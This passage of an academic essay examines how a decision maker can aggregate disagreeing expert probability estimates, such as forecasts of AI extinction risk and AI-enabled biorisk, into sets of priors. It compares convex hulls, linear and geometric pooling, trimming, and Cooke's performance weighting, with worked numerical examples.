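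The collaboration mostly supports the second explanation. After eight weeks, each side could list the other's main arguments well, although a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' list left out the argument that survival requires many things to go right. The groups also agreed on a good deal. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic saw a 30% chance that AI would lead to a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being. The median concerned participant put the chance at 40%, but placed most of that risk before 2100.

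The sceptics and the concerned participants differed in which precedents they trusted. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. No result due by 2030 is likely to show which precedent applies to AI, so a set of priors should leave room for both.

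A less flattering explanation is that people follow their own side. For each group, the most informative question that would be resolved by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would go down to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their estimates at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants are more likely to take a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of new information than to simply conform, but the study cannot separate the two. The more the gap reflects conformity, the weaker the case for including it in the set.

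The recruitment also made persuasion less likely. The sceptics had already spent months in the XPT and still gave less than 1%, so anyone the arguments had moved above that figure was ineligible.

The next table shows the intervals that several admission rules produce from the final forecasts. The maxmin decision depends on the upper end of each interval, and the unanimity decision depends on the lower end.

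| Whose estimates enter | Interval | Maxmin, threshold 1% | Maxmin, threshold 5% | Unanimity, threshold 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.12% | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| All sceptics | 0.0001% to 2% | Act | Decline | Decline |
| All concerned | 2.4% to 55% | Act | Act | Act |
| Both medians | 0.12% to 20% | Act | Act | Decline |
| All 22 | 0.0001% to 55% | Act | Act | Decline |
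| Nobody | 0% to 100% | Act | Act | Decline |

With a threshold of 1%, including the whole sceptical group leads to the same maxmin decision as including the concerned group. Replacing the sceptics' judgments with their median makes more difference than excluding the concerned group. With a threshold of 5%, the decision depends on which group is included. These intervals are unsuitable for a real decision because the organisers chose the participants for their extreme disagreement.

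### Selection, interests and shared training

Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to expect inflated estimates. People become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and colleagues then reinforce the belief. Within AI safety, a high estimate of doom can be a way of showing commitment. Narayanan and Kapoor also see a strong overlap between forecasters and the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common.

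This makes the number of worried people in a field weak evidence, though it does not show that a given estimate is wrong, since someone may have joined the field because she found the arguments convincing. It is a serious problem for a survey average, especially when most of the people invited do not reply, as happened with the AI Impacts surveys. If calm researchers ignore the invitation, the median rises, but the upper probability does not change, because it is set by the highest answer.

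The upper probability depends on how many people the analyst admits to the panel. Suppose each person independently has a 2% chance of giving an answer above the threshold. A panel of 11 then has a 20% chance of containing at least one such answer, and a panel of 100 has an 87% chance. Two surveys of the same profession can therefore lead to opposite maxmin decisions merely because one was larger.

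An interest can bias an estimate up or down. An AI company's employee might play down the danger to avoid regulation or exaggerate it to make the product seem powerful. A safety researcher's funding may depend on concern about the risk. Maxmin gives such people unusual influence. If one of 100 respondents believes the risk is 0.5% but writes 5% because she wants the measure adopted, she raises the average by only 0.045 percentage points. But if everyone else's estimate is below 1%, she reverses the maxmin decision. Excluding everybody with an interest would remove most of the people who know the technology, so it is better to publish the interests and bar people who have them from choosing the panel.

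Experts who share the same training provide less information than their number suggests. The median concerned participant's forecast would fall to 6% if three researchers changed their minds, so the eleven concerned forecasts are clearly not independent. Each additional person who holds a shared opinion gives it more weight in an average but does not change a set, which contains the opinion only once. However, a panel with a common background may omit reasonable views, making the set too narrow.

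Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued more broadly in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the most influential approach to existential risk relies on an unrepresentative moral outlook, and that the field should become more diverse and make its policy recommendations more democratic. Their criticism applies to the loss in the calculation as well as to the probability. A community that places great weight on future generations will assign extinction a larger loss and so set a lower action threshold. If its members also supply the probability estimates, they determine both the probability and the threshold that the decision maker compares it with.

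### Closer agreement on AI-enabled biorisk

Experts and superforecasters seem to agree more closely about the danger that AI will help someone cause an epidemic. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's estimate as 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but fell to 0.4% if the models were also protected against misuse and orders for synthetic DNA and RNA had to be screened.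 The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar.

In a later study, forecasters also revised their estimates when they received new evidence. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before and after a trial with 153 novices, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. With the internet alone, 6.6% of the novices completed three core laboratory tasks. With AI models as well, 5.2% did, far fewer than most forecasters had expected. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters saw these results and one another's predictions. Twenty-six lowered their estimated probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the middle half of the estimates covered a notably narrower range.

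Some of the disagreement about this risk, then, came from missing information, and the analyst should share such results before recording anyone's estimate. But individuals can still differ widely when medians are similar. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, so a quarter of the panel answered 1% or more.

The severity of the event may also explain part of the contrast with AI extinction. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths in 2028 is closer to experience than the end of humanity by 2100. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters in the XPT generally gave lower probabilities than biorisk experts did for catastrophe and extinction from pathogens. Some of those experts were in the sample because they studied existential risk, so they may not represent their profession.

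### The case for admitting nobody

In an essay they reissued in 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that public policy should not use any estimates of existential risk from AI. They see three ways to justify a probability. First, it can come from past cases, but nothing resembles extinction by AI closely enough. Second, it can come from a reliable theory. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts this way, but no such theory exists for technology and governance. Third, a forecaster can offer a subjective judgment and ask people to trust her record.

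They argue that no record can justify that trust. If one forecaster always reports the true probability, and another does the same except that she never goes below 1%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better under a standard logarithmic score. This is a strong objection to anyone who claims to know that a risk is 0.1% rather than 1%. It has less force against an estimate of 20%, because a person who gives 20% to events that almost never happen soon acquires a bad record. But building such a record requires forecasts of comparable events, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that there are any.

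Their case is also about legitimacy. They believe a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that those who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. They recommend policies that do good on balance even if the risk is negligible.

A decision maker who admits no judgment is left with every probability from 0 to 1. Under maxmin, she pays for the protective measure in Example 1 at any cost below 100, because it removes a tenth of a loss of 1,000 that she treats as certain. With the panel of sceptics, whose upper probability was 2%, she would pay at most 2. So under maxmin, excluding all estimates as unreliable favours protection more strongly than admitting the estimate of the most worried person in the collaboration would.

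Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this is a reason to reject maxmin, but their own test, that a policy should help even if the risk is negligible, relies on the lower end of the interval. The test excludes every measure whose only benefit is preventing the catastrophe, however cheap the measure is. If the set contains every probability, the evidence has no influence on which policy is chosen, and the choice depends entirely on the decision rule.

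The result is different when protection has dangers of its own. If both risks in Example 2 can have any probability from 0 to 1, the worst expected loss is 1.5*L* for both release and delay. Any further loss from delay then makes release the better option under maxmin. This would suit Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk. One of their readers objects that if nobody can estimate the risk from AI, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader adds that policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk turns out to be high.

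Their objections are better used as conditions for including an estimate. An analyst can require reasons for each estimate, publish those reasons, and refuse to treat a forecaster's record as proof.

### A rule to write down in advance

The analyst can publish a rule like this one before she knows anyone's number:

1. Reserve equal numbers of places for domain experts and superforecasters, and state the qualifications for each. For AI, the domain experts should include people who study weapons, robotics and regulation, because much of the dispute is about these.
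2. Fix the size of the panel and draw the names by lot from everyone qualified. No funder or interested party nominates members, and nobody uses a person's known estimate to admit or exclude her. Publish the number who decline.
3. Keep a few further places for outsiders who submit a public argument, and draw lots if too many qualify.
4. Give everyone the same evidence. Ask each member for written reasons, her interests, and the names of people whose change of mind would most affect her own. If the same names keep appearing, draw additional members from outside that circle.
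5. Have reviewers from both sides check the reasons with the probabilities removed. They may exclude a member only for a fault that she refuses to correct, such as answering a different question or relying on a factual error.

Failure to persuade the other side should not count as a fault. If it did, the reviewers would have had to exclude nearly all the participants in the adversarial collaboration, and the interval would again run from 0 to 1.

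## Turning individual estimates into a set: the convex hull and its alternatives

Once the panel has answered, the analyst has one probability assignment from each expert and must decide what else belongs in the set. The most common choice is the convex hull, which adds every weighted average. If *n* experts hold the assignments P₁ to Pₙ, the hull contains every

P = λ₁P₁ + … + λₙPₙ

whose weights λ₁ to λₙ are at least zero and add up to one. For a single yes-or-no event, this is the interval from the lowest estimate to the highest. Experts who answer 0.2%, 1% and 3% produce the interval from 0.2% to 3%.

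With two events, each expert is a point on a plane. The hull of two experts is the line segment between their points, and the hull of three is usually a triangle. Example 2 shows why this shape matters. As a fraction of *L*, the expected loss was p + q/2 for releasing the technology now and p/2 + q for delaying it, where *p* is the technology's own risk and *q* the risk it would reduce. Suppose the two experts now give these estimates:

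| | Expert A (p = 3%, q = 2%) | Expert B (p = 0.2%, q = 3.6%) | Both high (p = 3%, q = 3.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 4.0% | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Delay | 3.5% | 3.7% | 5.1% |

Under the hull, the worst expected loss is 4.0% for release and 3.7% for delay, so maxmin favours delay. If the analyst keeps only the two intervals and combines them freely, the worst expected loss is 4.8% for release and 5.1% for delay, so maxmin favours release. That decision again depends on a pair of estimates that neither expert believes, which combines A's high estimate of the risk from the technology with B's high estimate of the risk of doing without it.

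With the numbers in the first version of Example 2, the same shortcut changed the decision from release to delay. So combining the intervals freely can err in either direction, and the analyst can't treat it as a cautious approximation. The analyst needs each expert's answers to both questions together, so a survey report that gives only the range for each question is not enough.

### Weights on the experts

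The usual justification for including averages that no expert holds is a principle of unanimity. Suppose the decision maker wants a single probability assignment and, whatever the utility function, wants to agree with the experts whenever they all expect one option to do at least as well as another. Then, under some technical conditions, her assignment must be a weighted average of theirs.

Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010), in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, extend this result to sets of priors. In their model, the decision maker and the experts share a utility function, each has a set of priors, and all of them use maxmin. Their main condition is Expert Uncertainty Aversion. If every expert values an option at least as highly as some weighted average of the values of several other options, the decision maker must do so too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when there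 is a closed, convex set Λ of weights such that

V₀(f) = min over λ in Λ of [λ₁V₁(f) + … + λₙVₙ(f)],

where V₀ is the decision maker's valuation of option *f* and V₁ to Vₙ are the experts' valuations. Equivalently, her set of priors contains every average of the experts' priors that uses weights from Λ. If Λ contains all possible weights and each expert has a single prior, her set is the convex hull. If Λ contains only one list of weights, she has a single pooled assignment. Any other choice of Λ gives something in between.

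Ordinary unanimity, which compares an option with only one other, would not be enough. Suppose one expert is sure only that rain is at least as likely as sunshine, and another is sure only of the reverse. Only even odds are compatible with both views. A decision maker who adopts even odds never goes against a unanimous ranking, but she has derived an exact probability from two unsure experts. Crès and colleagues find such confidence poorly justified, and their stronger condition rules it out.

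The formula also saves work, because the decision maker needs only each expert's valuation of each option, not the probabilities behind it. In Example 2, these valuations are the four losses in the first two columns of the table. An expert who thinks the two catastrophes are connected can include the connection in her calculation, so the analyst doesn't have to reconstruct it.

The case for a smaller Λ is that the hull ignores how many experts hold each view. If nine experts say 40% and one says 10%, the hull runs from 10% to 40%, and it would be the same if nine said 10% and one said 40%. If the decision maker gives no expert more than 20% of the weight, the interval is 34% to 40% in the first case and 10% to 16% in the second.

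Such a cap can change the decision in Example 2. Let *m* be the largest weight that either expert may receive. The worst expected loss is then (2 + 2m)% for release and (3.5 + 0.2m)% for delay, so maxmin favours delay only if *m* exceeds five sixths. With equal weights alone, release is clearly better, with an expected loss of 3.0% against 3.6% for delay. The case for delay therefore depends on taking seriously the possibility that expert A deserves almost all the weight.

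The theorem leaves the choice of Λ open. Crès and colleagues say that Λ may reflect both what the decision maker knows about the experts' reliability and how much she dislikes uncertainty. Two governments with the same survey and the same information could therefore use different sets. If the set is meant to represent only beliefs, the analyst should justify any cap by facts about the experts, such as a shared source of information, rather than by how cautious she wants to be.

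### Objections to convexity

Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, accept sets of probabilities but deny that such a set must contain every average of its members. Suppose a manufacturer has made a die so that either 1 has probability 3/12 and 2 has probability 1/12, or the other way round, and each other face has probability 2/12. The average of the two assignments describes a fair die, although everybody knows the die is biased.

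Averaging can also make events dependent when all the experts consider them independent. Suppose one expert thinks a coin lands heads 10% of the time, another thinks 50%, and both regard the tosses as independent. Their probabilities for two heads in a row are then 1% and 25%. The equal-weight average gives heads a probability of 30% on each toss, but it gives two heads in a row 13%, not the 9% that independence would require. In effect, a first head counts as evidence for the second expert's view.

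Kyburg and Pittarelli show that someone who bets at the odds in this average can lose money. She pays $13 for a ticket worth $100 if both tosses are heads, and accepts $25.50 for a ticket worth $150 if the first toss is heads and the second is tails. Both prices are fair according to the average. But if the tosses are independent and the chance of heads is strictly between 10% and 50%, she loses money on average, and at 30% her expected loss is $10.

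Another objection is that the hull creates needless indecision. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed that an option is permissible if it is best under at least one prior in the set. Under this rule, a compromise that no expert ranks first can become permissible because it is best under some average of their priors.

Most of this does not matter under maxmin, because a set and its hull give the same decision. The expected loss under an average of two assignments is the average of their expected losses, so it can't be greater than both. Adding the averages therefore leaves every worst case unchanged. A maxmin chooser can add the fair die to her set without changing her decisions. She also refuses the pair of bets on the coin if she considers every chance of heads from 10% to 50%, because her worst expected result is a loss of $10.

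The loss of independence does matter if she uses a single average or caps the weights, because the experts' own assignments are then no longer in the set and the worst case may be a mixture. The error is small for small risks. If both experts in Example 2 regard the catastrophes as independent, their probabilities that both will happen average 0.034%, while multiplying the averaged risks gives 0.045%. The error would be more serious for risks of 20% or 50%, or for risks that recur over many centuries.

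Kyburg and Pittarelli also point to another rule for groups, suggested by the statistician Leonard Savage. For each option, the group calculates how far it falls short of each member's favourite by that member's own estimates, then chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. In Example 2, release falls short by 0.5 percentage points according to A, while delay falls short by 1.7 according to B. Savage's rule therefore selects release, whereas maxmin selects delay. Here too, replacing the two experts with their hull makes no difference, so the different choices are due to the rules.

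### Too wide and too narrow

The convex hull never shrinks as experts are added, even if a thousand more people all give the same moderate answer. Removing the most extreme experts would narrow it, but doing so would require a separate justification.

The hull can also be too narrow, because it contains nothing beyond the experts' most extreme estimates. If all the experts share a mistake, the whole interval can be in the wrong place.

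The convex hull can be too narrow even when no expert has made a mistake. Suppose two experts both start with a probability of 1%. Each then learns something different that raises her estimate to 5%, multiplying the odds by about 5.2. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given whether the catastrophe will happen, someone who knew both would multiply the original odds by about 27 and arrive at 21.5%. But the hull of the experts' estimates contains only 5%. This is another reason to let experts share their evidence before recording their final answers.

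Finally, a hull of single estimates leaves out each expert's own uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, measured this uncertainty in the first three waves of LEAP, which then had 339 experts. For quantities such as the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI, experts usually gave a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. Murphy and colleagues fitted a distribution to each expert's answers, averaged the distributions, and split the variance of the result. Across all such questions, uncertainty within experts accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement between them for 51%.

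If within-expert uncertainty and disagreement between experts contribute equally to the variance, the standard deviation of the combined distribution is about 1.4 times that of the experts' central forecasts. The middle half of the distribution can widen by less. For work hours in 2030, it ran from 9% to 30% for the experts' medians and from 7.3% to 34.6% for the combined distribution. Within-expert uncertainty accounted for 53% of the variance on that question and 41% on the share of new drug sales in 2030 that will come from drugs discovered with AI.

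These percentages don't carry over directly to the risk of catastrophe. An expert can give a range for a quantity because she is unsure how large it will be. Her probability of extinction already expresses her uncertainty about whether it will happen, so a range around that probability would express doubt about whether the probability is right. LEAP asks for a single probability for yes-or-no events, so it does not measure this doubt. Still, the figures make it implausible that experts who disagree so much have no doubts about their own estimates. If an expert states an interval, the analyst can include all of it in the hull, as the theorem of Crès and colleagues allows.

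### A neighbourhood around the average

An analyst who finds the hull too wide and a single average too confident can start from the average and admit only weights close to it. Athanassoglou and Bosetti (2014), in *Setting environmental policy when experts disagree*, do this with a radius *b*. They admit a list of weights if

√[(λ₁ − 1/n)² + … + (λₙ − 1/n)²] ≤ b.

At b = 0, only the equal-weight average remains. At b = √((n − 1)/n), the set is the full hull.

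The radius is easier to choose once one knows that it limits the influence of every group of experts. The largest weight that *k* of the *n* experts can have together is

k/n + b√(k(n − k)/n),

or 1 if this is greater than 1. With 14 experts, a radius of 0.25 allows any one of them up to 31% of the weight, and a radius of 0.55 allows up to 60%. The analyst can therefore begin with the largest influence that a single expert ought to have, and calculate *b* from it. In Example 2, the cap of five sixths at which the decision changes corresponds to a radius of 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.71.

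Athanassoglou and Bosetti tested the method on a survey from 2010 and 2011 about European Union research on solar power. They had usable answers from 14 experts, who gave probabilities for the cost of solar electricity in 2030 if the research budget stayed the same, rose by 50% or doubled. They used an economic model to convert each cost into a benefit, then subtracted the cost of the research. The table gives the expected net benefit in billions of dollars.

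| Research budget | Equal weights | Worst case, full hull | Best case, full hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.36 | −3.67 | 22.7 |
| Up by 50% | 7.8 | −5.5 | 33.3 |
| Doubled | about 20 | −7.35 | 70.9 |

Doubling the budget is the best option with equal weights, but maxmin over the full hull selects the unchanged budget. The most pessimistic expert expected practically no benefit from the research, so its whole cost is lost in the worst cases, and the other 13 experts' estimates don't affect the choice.

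Athanassoglou and Bosetti take a weighted average of the worst and best cases rather than using only maxmin, and vary both the radius and the weight on the worst case. Doubling the budget was best over most of the range, and leaving it unchanged was best only when the radius and that weight were both very high. Raising it by 50% was never best. The result also held under many changes to the panel, although three of the experts, taken alone, would have led to a completely different ranking.

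They say that no single value of *b* is objectively correct, and recommend examining a range. They also suggest that readers who reject special rules for ambiguity can start with equal weights and see how small a change in *b* would alter the decision. If a very small change is enough, the weights deserve more thought.

The method has a serious weakness when the experts fall into opposing camps. Athanassoglou and Bosetti give the example of two experts, one who says the water in a container is freezing and one who says it is boiling. If one of them must be right, a set with a small radius contains only tepid temperatures, all of which are wrong.

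The same may be true of AI risk. In the adversarial collaboration, the median final estimates were 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned participants. If neither median can have more than 60% of the weight, the interval runs from 8.1% to 12.0% and excludes both medians. If the threshold for action is 1%, the protective measure would satisfy even a unanimity rule, although the sceptics would reject it. If the threshold is 15%, the concerned participants would adopt the measure but maxmin would rule it out.

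The centre of the neighbourhood is also an average, so a large group with a shared opinion can pull it towards that opinion. A neighbourhood is therefore easier to defend when the experts form a single cluster with a few outliers, and when the rule for selecting experts has kept any one group from dominating the panel.

### Pooling into a single assignment

Some decision makers want only one probability assignment, and they still have to decide how to average. Linear pooling takes the weighted arithmetic mean. Geometric pooling, also known as logarithmic pooling, multiplies the experts' probabilities for each possible state, with the weights as exponents, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

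P(s) ∝ P₁(s)^λ₁ × … × Pₙ(s)^λₙ.

For a single yes-or-no event, this is the geometric mean of the experts' odds.

Linear and geometric pooling can give very different results when probabilities are small. If nine experts say 0.1% and one says 20%, the equally weighted linear pool is 2.1% and the geometric pool is 0.17%. With the 1% action threshold from Example 1, only the linear pool supports taking the protective measure. The highest estimate has the most influence on a linear pool, while a geometric pool is very sensitive to tiny estimates and becomes zero if any expert answers exactly zero. This is a problem if, as Grace suspects, many survey answers of 0% stand for small nonzero probabilities.

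An argument for geometric pooling is that it is externally Bayesian, which means that pooling and updating give the same result in either order. Take the two estimates of *p* in Example 2, 3% and 0.2%. Suppose both experts consider some new evidence ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. They update to 23.6% and 2.0%, and the linear pool of these is 12.8%. If the analyst instead pools first, she gets 1.6%, which the same evidence raises to 14.0%. With geometric pooling, the result is 7.3% in either order. A government that uses linear pooling could therefore reach different conclusions depending on whether it surveyed the experts before or after the evidence arrived.

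This property is less compelling if the weights represent the probability that each expert is right. Expert A considered the evidence more likely than B did, so observing it should raise her weight. Updating the linear pool raises it from 50% to about 55.5%, while geometric pooling keeps the weights fixed. The full convex hull avoids the problem because it contains the averages for all weights, both before and after the update.

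Geometric pooling also preserves independence. If every expert treats two events as independent, they are independent in the pooled distribution. But the results depend on how finely the analyst divides the possibilities. Suppose one expert gives 4% to a catastrophe through engineered disease and 0.1% to one through loss of control, and another gives the same numbers the other way round. Both put the total risk at 4.1%. The analyst also gets 4.1% if she pools their totals, but she gets 1.3% if she pools the two kinds of catastrophe and the case of no catastrophe, and then adds up the risks. If a measure is justified only when the total risk exceeds 2%, she would then reject it even though both experts support it. Any weighted arithmetic average of the experts' probabilities would keep the total at 4.1%.

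Linear pooling gives the same total however the analyst divides the possibilities. Kyburg and Pittarelli consider this a fault because it can waste information. In their example, someone asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California. Their answers look equally sensible until the questioner learns that one professor is certain Nixon is an extraterrestrial. But the analyst can deal with this by reading the experts' reasons before choosing the weights.

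Knüppel and Krüger (2019), in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*, study linear pooling of forecasts that each give a whole distribution for a quantity. A linear pool of such forecasts counts disagreement between forecasters as additional uncertainty, and they find that this can bias the pool when the disagreement has no predictive value. An alternative that ignores disagreement did better, sometimes much better, in simulations and several applications. Nobody can check in the same way whether disagreement about extinction has predictive value.

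Varying the weights in a geometric pool also produces a set of priors. If all weights are allowed, the maxmin decision in Example 2 is the same as under linear pooling. Both risks are well below 50%, so each geometric pool gives risks no higher than the linear pool with the same weights, and the worst cases are still the experts' own estimates. With a cap on the weights, the two methods can lead to different decisions. If neither expert can have more than 90% of the weight, the worst expected losses under linear pooling are 3.8% for release and 3.7% for delay, which favours delay. Under geometric pooling they are 3.4% and 3.5%, which favours release.

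## Trimming outliers and weighting experts by track record

The hull of a real panel can be very wide. In the XPT, the highest probability that any of 88 superforecasters gave for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. All but two of the 29 AI experts gave answers between roughly 0.1% and near certainty. The 15 specialists in general existential risk agreed most closely, but their answers still differed by one or two orders of magnitude. An analyst who wants a narrower set can remove the extreme answers or give more weight to people who have been accurate before.

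### Trimming as a vote

The forum post *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* gives percentiles of yearly risk estimates from 163 participants, with all groups pooled. Compounded over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, the nonzero estimates of extinction risk from AI range from 1 in 100 billion to 92%. The 5th percentile is about 0.0001%, the median 1.0% and the 95th percentile 37%. For extinction from nuclear war, the corresponding percentiles are about 0.0007%, 0.1% and 4%.

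In Example 1, a maxmin chooser will pay up to 100 times her upper probability for the measure, which costs 1.

| Answers kept | Upper probability | Highest cost worth paying | Maxmin, threshold 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92% | 92 | Act |
| Middle 90% | 37% | 37 | Act |
| Middle 80% | Between 1% and 37% | Between 1 and 37 | Act, or at worst a tie |
| Middle 50% | Between 1% and 37% | Between 1 and 37 | Act, or at worst a tie |
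| Median only | 1.0% | 1 | Tie |

Trimming equally at both ends can't push the upper probability below the median. Here the median equals the threshold, so trimming never changes the decision to declining the measure. For a measure that costs 50, the threshold is 50%, and dropping the top twentieth of the answers is enough to change the decision.

A quarter of the superforecasters answered 1% or more, so the middle half of their answers ends at about 1%. Using their answers alone, maxmin favours the measure if the analyst keeps much more than the middle half, but not if she keeps much less. The AI experts' median is 3%, so for their answers maxmin favours the measure however much she trims.

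Trimming equal numbers of answers from both ends doesn't change the median, but under maxmin it sets a quota of experts who must put the risk above the threshold before protection is justified. If the analyst removes the top 5% of answers, the upper probability exceeds the threshold only if more than 5% of the panel gave an answer above it. Keeping the middle 80% raises the quota to 10%, keeping the middle 50% raises it to 25%, and keeping only the median requires a majority. The analyst should therefore defend her choice of trim as a choice of quota.

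A quota does solve one problem with the untrimmed set, which is that a larger panel is more likely to contain someone alarmed. In the earlier example of 100 people who each have a 2% chance of answering above the threshold, removing the five highest and five lowest answers cuts the chance that any answer above the threshold remains from 87% to about 1.5%.

Removing a fixed share of the answers has the same effect whether they are written as probabilities or as logarithms, because their order is the same, but rules based on distance can give different results. One common rule removes any answer that lies outside the middle half of the answers by more than one and a half times the width of that half. Suppose the middle half of a panel runs from 0.1% to 1%. On the probability scale, the rule removes everything above 2.35% and can never remove a low answer, since the lower limit is negative.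 On the logarithmic scale, it keeps everything from about 0.003% to 32%. The rule therefore removes an answer of 20% only on the probability scale, and an answer of 0.0001% only on the logarithmic scale. The choice of scale can decide whether a maxmin chooser with a threshold of 5% acts.

### Cooke's classical model

Trimming ignores whether an extreme expert has been right before. Roger Cooke's classical model accounts for this by scoring experts on seed questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) sets out the standard calculation.

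For each of *N* seed questions, an expert states three values. She thinks that the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, an even chance of being below the middle one, and a 95% chance of being below the highest. The values divide the possible answers into four bins, with probabilities p₁ to p₄ of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true answers that fell into each bin, the analyst calculates

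T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + … + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)].

*T* is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance. The analyst calculates it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

The information score rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains the true answer and every expert's values, and extends it by 10% at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the fractions of this interval that the expert's bins occupy, her information on the question is

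p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + … + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄),

and her score is the average over all the questions.

Each expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her information score, but experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst usually chooses the cut-off that gives the pool the best combined score on the seed questions, scoring the pool as if it were another expert. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, explains that the theory requires a cut-off above zero but does not fix its level, and that some practitioners set it low enough to keep every expert.

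Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions and also estimate the risk in Example 1. For each question, they give three values on a scale from 0 to 100. The cautious expert gives 20, 50 and 80. The other two put their low and high values 10 below and 10 above the middle value.

| Expert | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Weight, cut-off 0.05 | Estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
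| Cautious | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 62% | 3% |
| Precise | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 38% | 0.5% |
| Overconfident | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 1.15 | 0% | 20% |

The overconfident expert missed only one more answer at each end than the precise expert, but her calibration score is about 56 times lower. The equal-weight average of the three estimates is 7.8%, and the performance-weighted average is 2.0%. With a threshold of 5%, only the equal-weight average justifies the measure.

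The analyst can also use the scores to narrow the set of priors without reducing it to one number. Taking the convex hull of the experts who pass the cut-off shrinks the interval from 0.5–20% to 0.5–3%. She could instead restrict the set of weights by assigning four fifths of the weight according to the performance scores and leaving the last fifth free. If only the two experts who passed can receive the free fifth, the interval is 1.7–2.2%. If the overconfident expert can receive it too, the interval is 1.7–5.6%, and a maxmin chooser with a threshold of 5% would then act.

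### How well performance weights predict

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. When it scored the pooled judgments on the same seed questions that had determined the weights, performance weighting beat equal weighting in all but one study. This is a weak test, and *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises an earlier comparison of this kind for reusing the seed questions and for judging the method by its own score.

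Colson and Cooke therefore also used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to score the pools, and did this for every possible split. Performance weighting scored better in 26 of the 33 studies, a result with a probability of about 0.001 if the two methods were equally good. The typical ratio of their combined scores fell from 3.4 to 1.4.

The remaining advantage of performance weighting comes from narrower ranges. On new questions, the performance-weighted pool was about twice as informative as the equal-weight pool, but its calibration score was only about three quarters as high. That trade-off may be worthwhile for someone choosing between engineering estimates, but someone who uses a set of priors to avoid false precision could take it as a reason to prefer equal weights.

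Other tests have been less favourable. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested how the method performs on new data by removing one seed question at a time and predicting it from the others. Performance weighting won in 9 of 14 studies, which is not statistically significant. Cooke replied with a test on 13 larger studies, using each half of the seed questions to predict the other half. Performance weighting won 20 of the 26 comparisons.

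Colson and Cooke argue that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. Suppose one expert gives heads a probability of 80%, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. Both experts predicted the tosses equally well, so they get equal weights. If the analyst removes a tail, the expert who favoured heads gets four times the other's weight, and the pool gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%. Likewise, if the analyst removes a head, the pool gives the missing head a probability of only 32%. This is a good reason to discount Clemen's count, although Cooke invented the method and so has an interest in the outcome.

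Clemen also asked whether the scheme rewards honest answers to each question, and it may not. An expert whose ten ranges all contain the truth, with five true answers above her middle values and five below, gets a calibration score of 0.55. She can raise it to 0.68 by deliberately placing one range far too high.

The chi-squared calculation also treats the seed questions as independent, so when they share a cause, one surprise that affects many answers looks like many separate errors. In Calleo's simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts in a test meant to reject 5%. In three real studies on political violence, terrorism and oil markets, his baseline estimate is that 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a remaining correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them carries at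 most as much information as about 15 independent ones.

### What the XPT's resolved questions reveal

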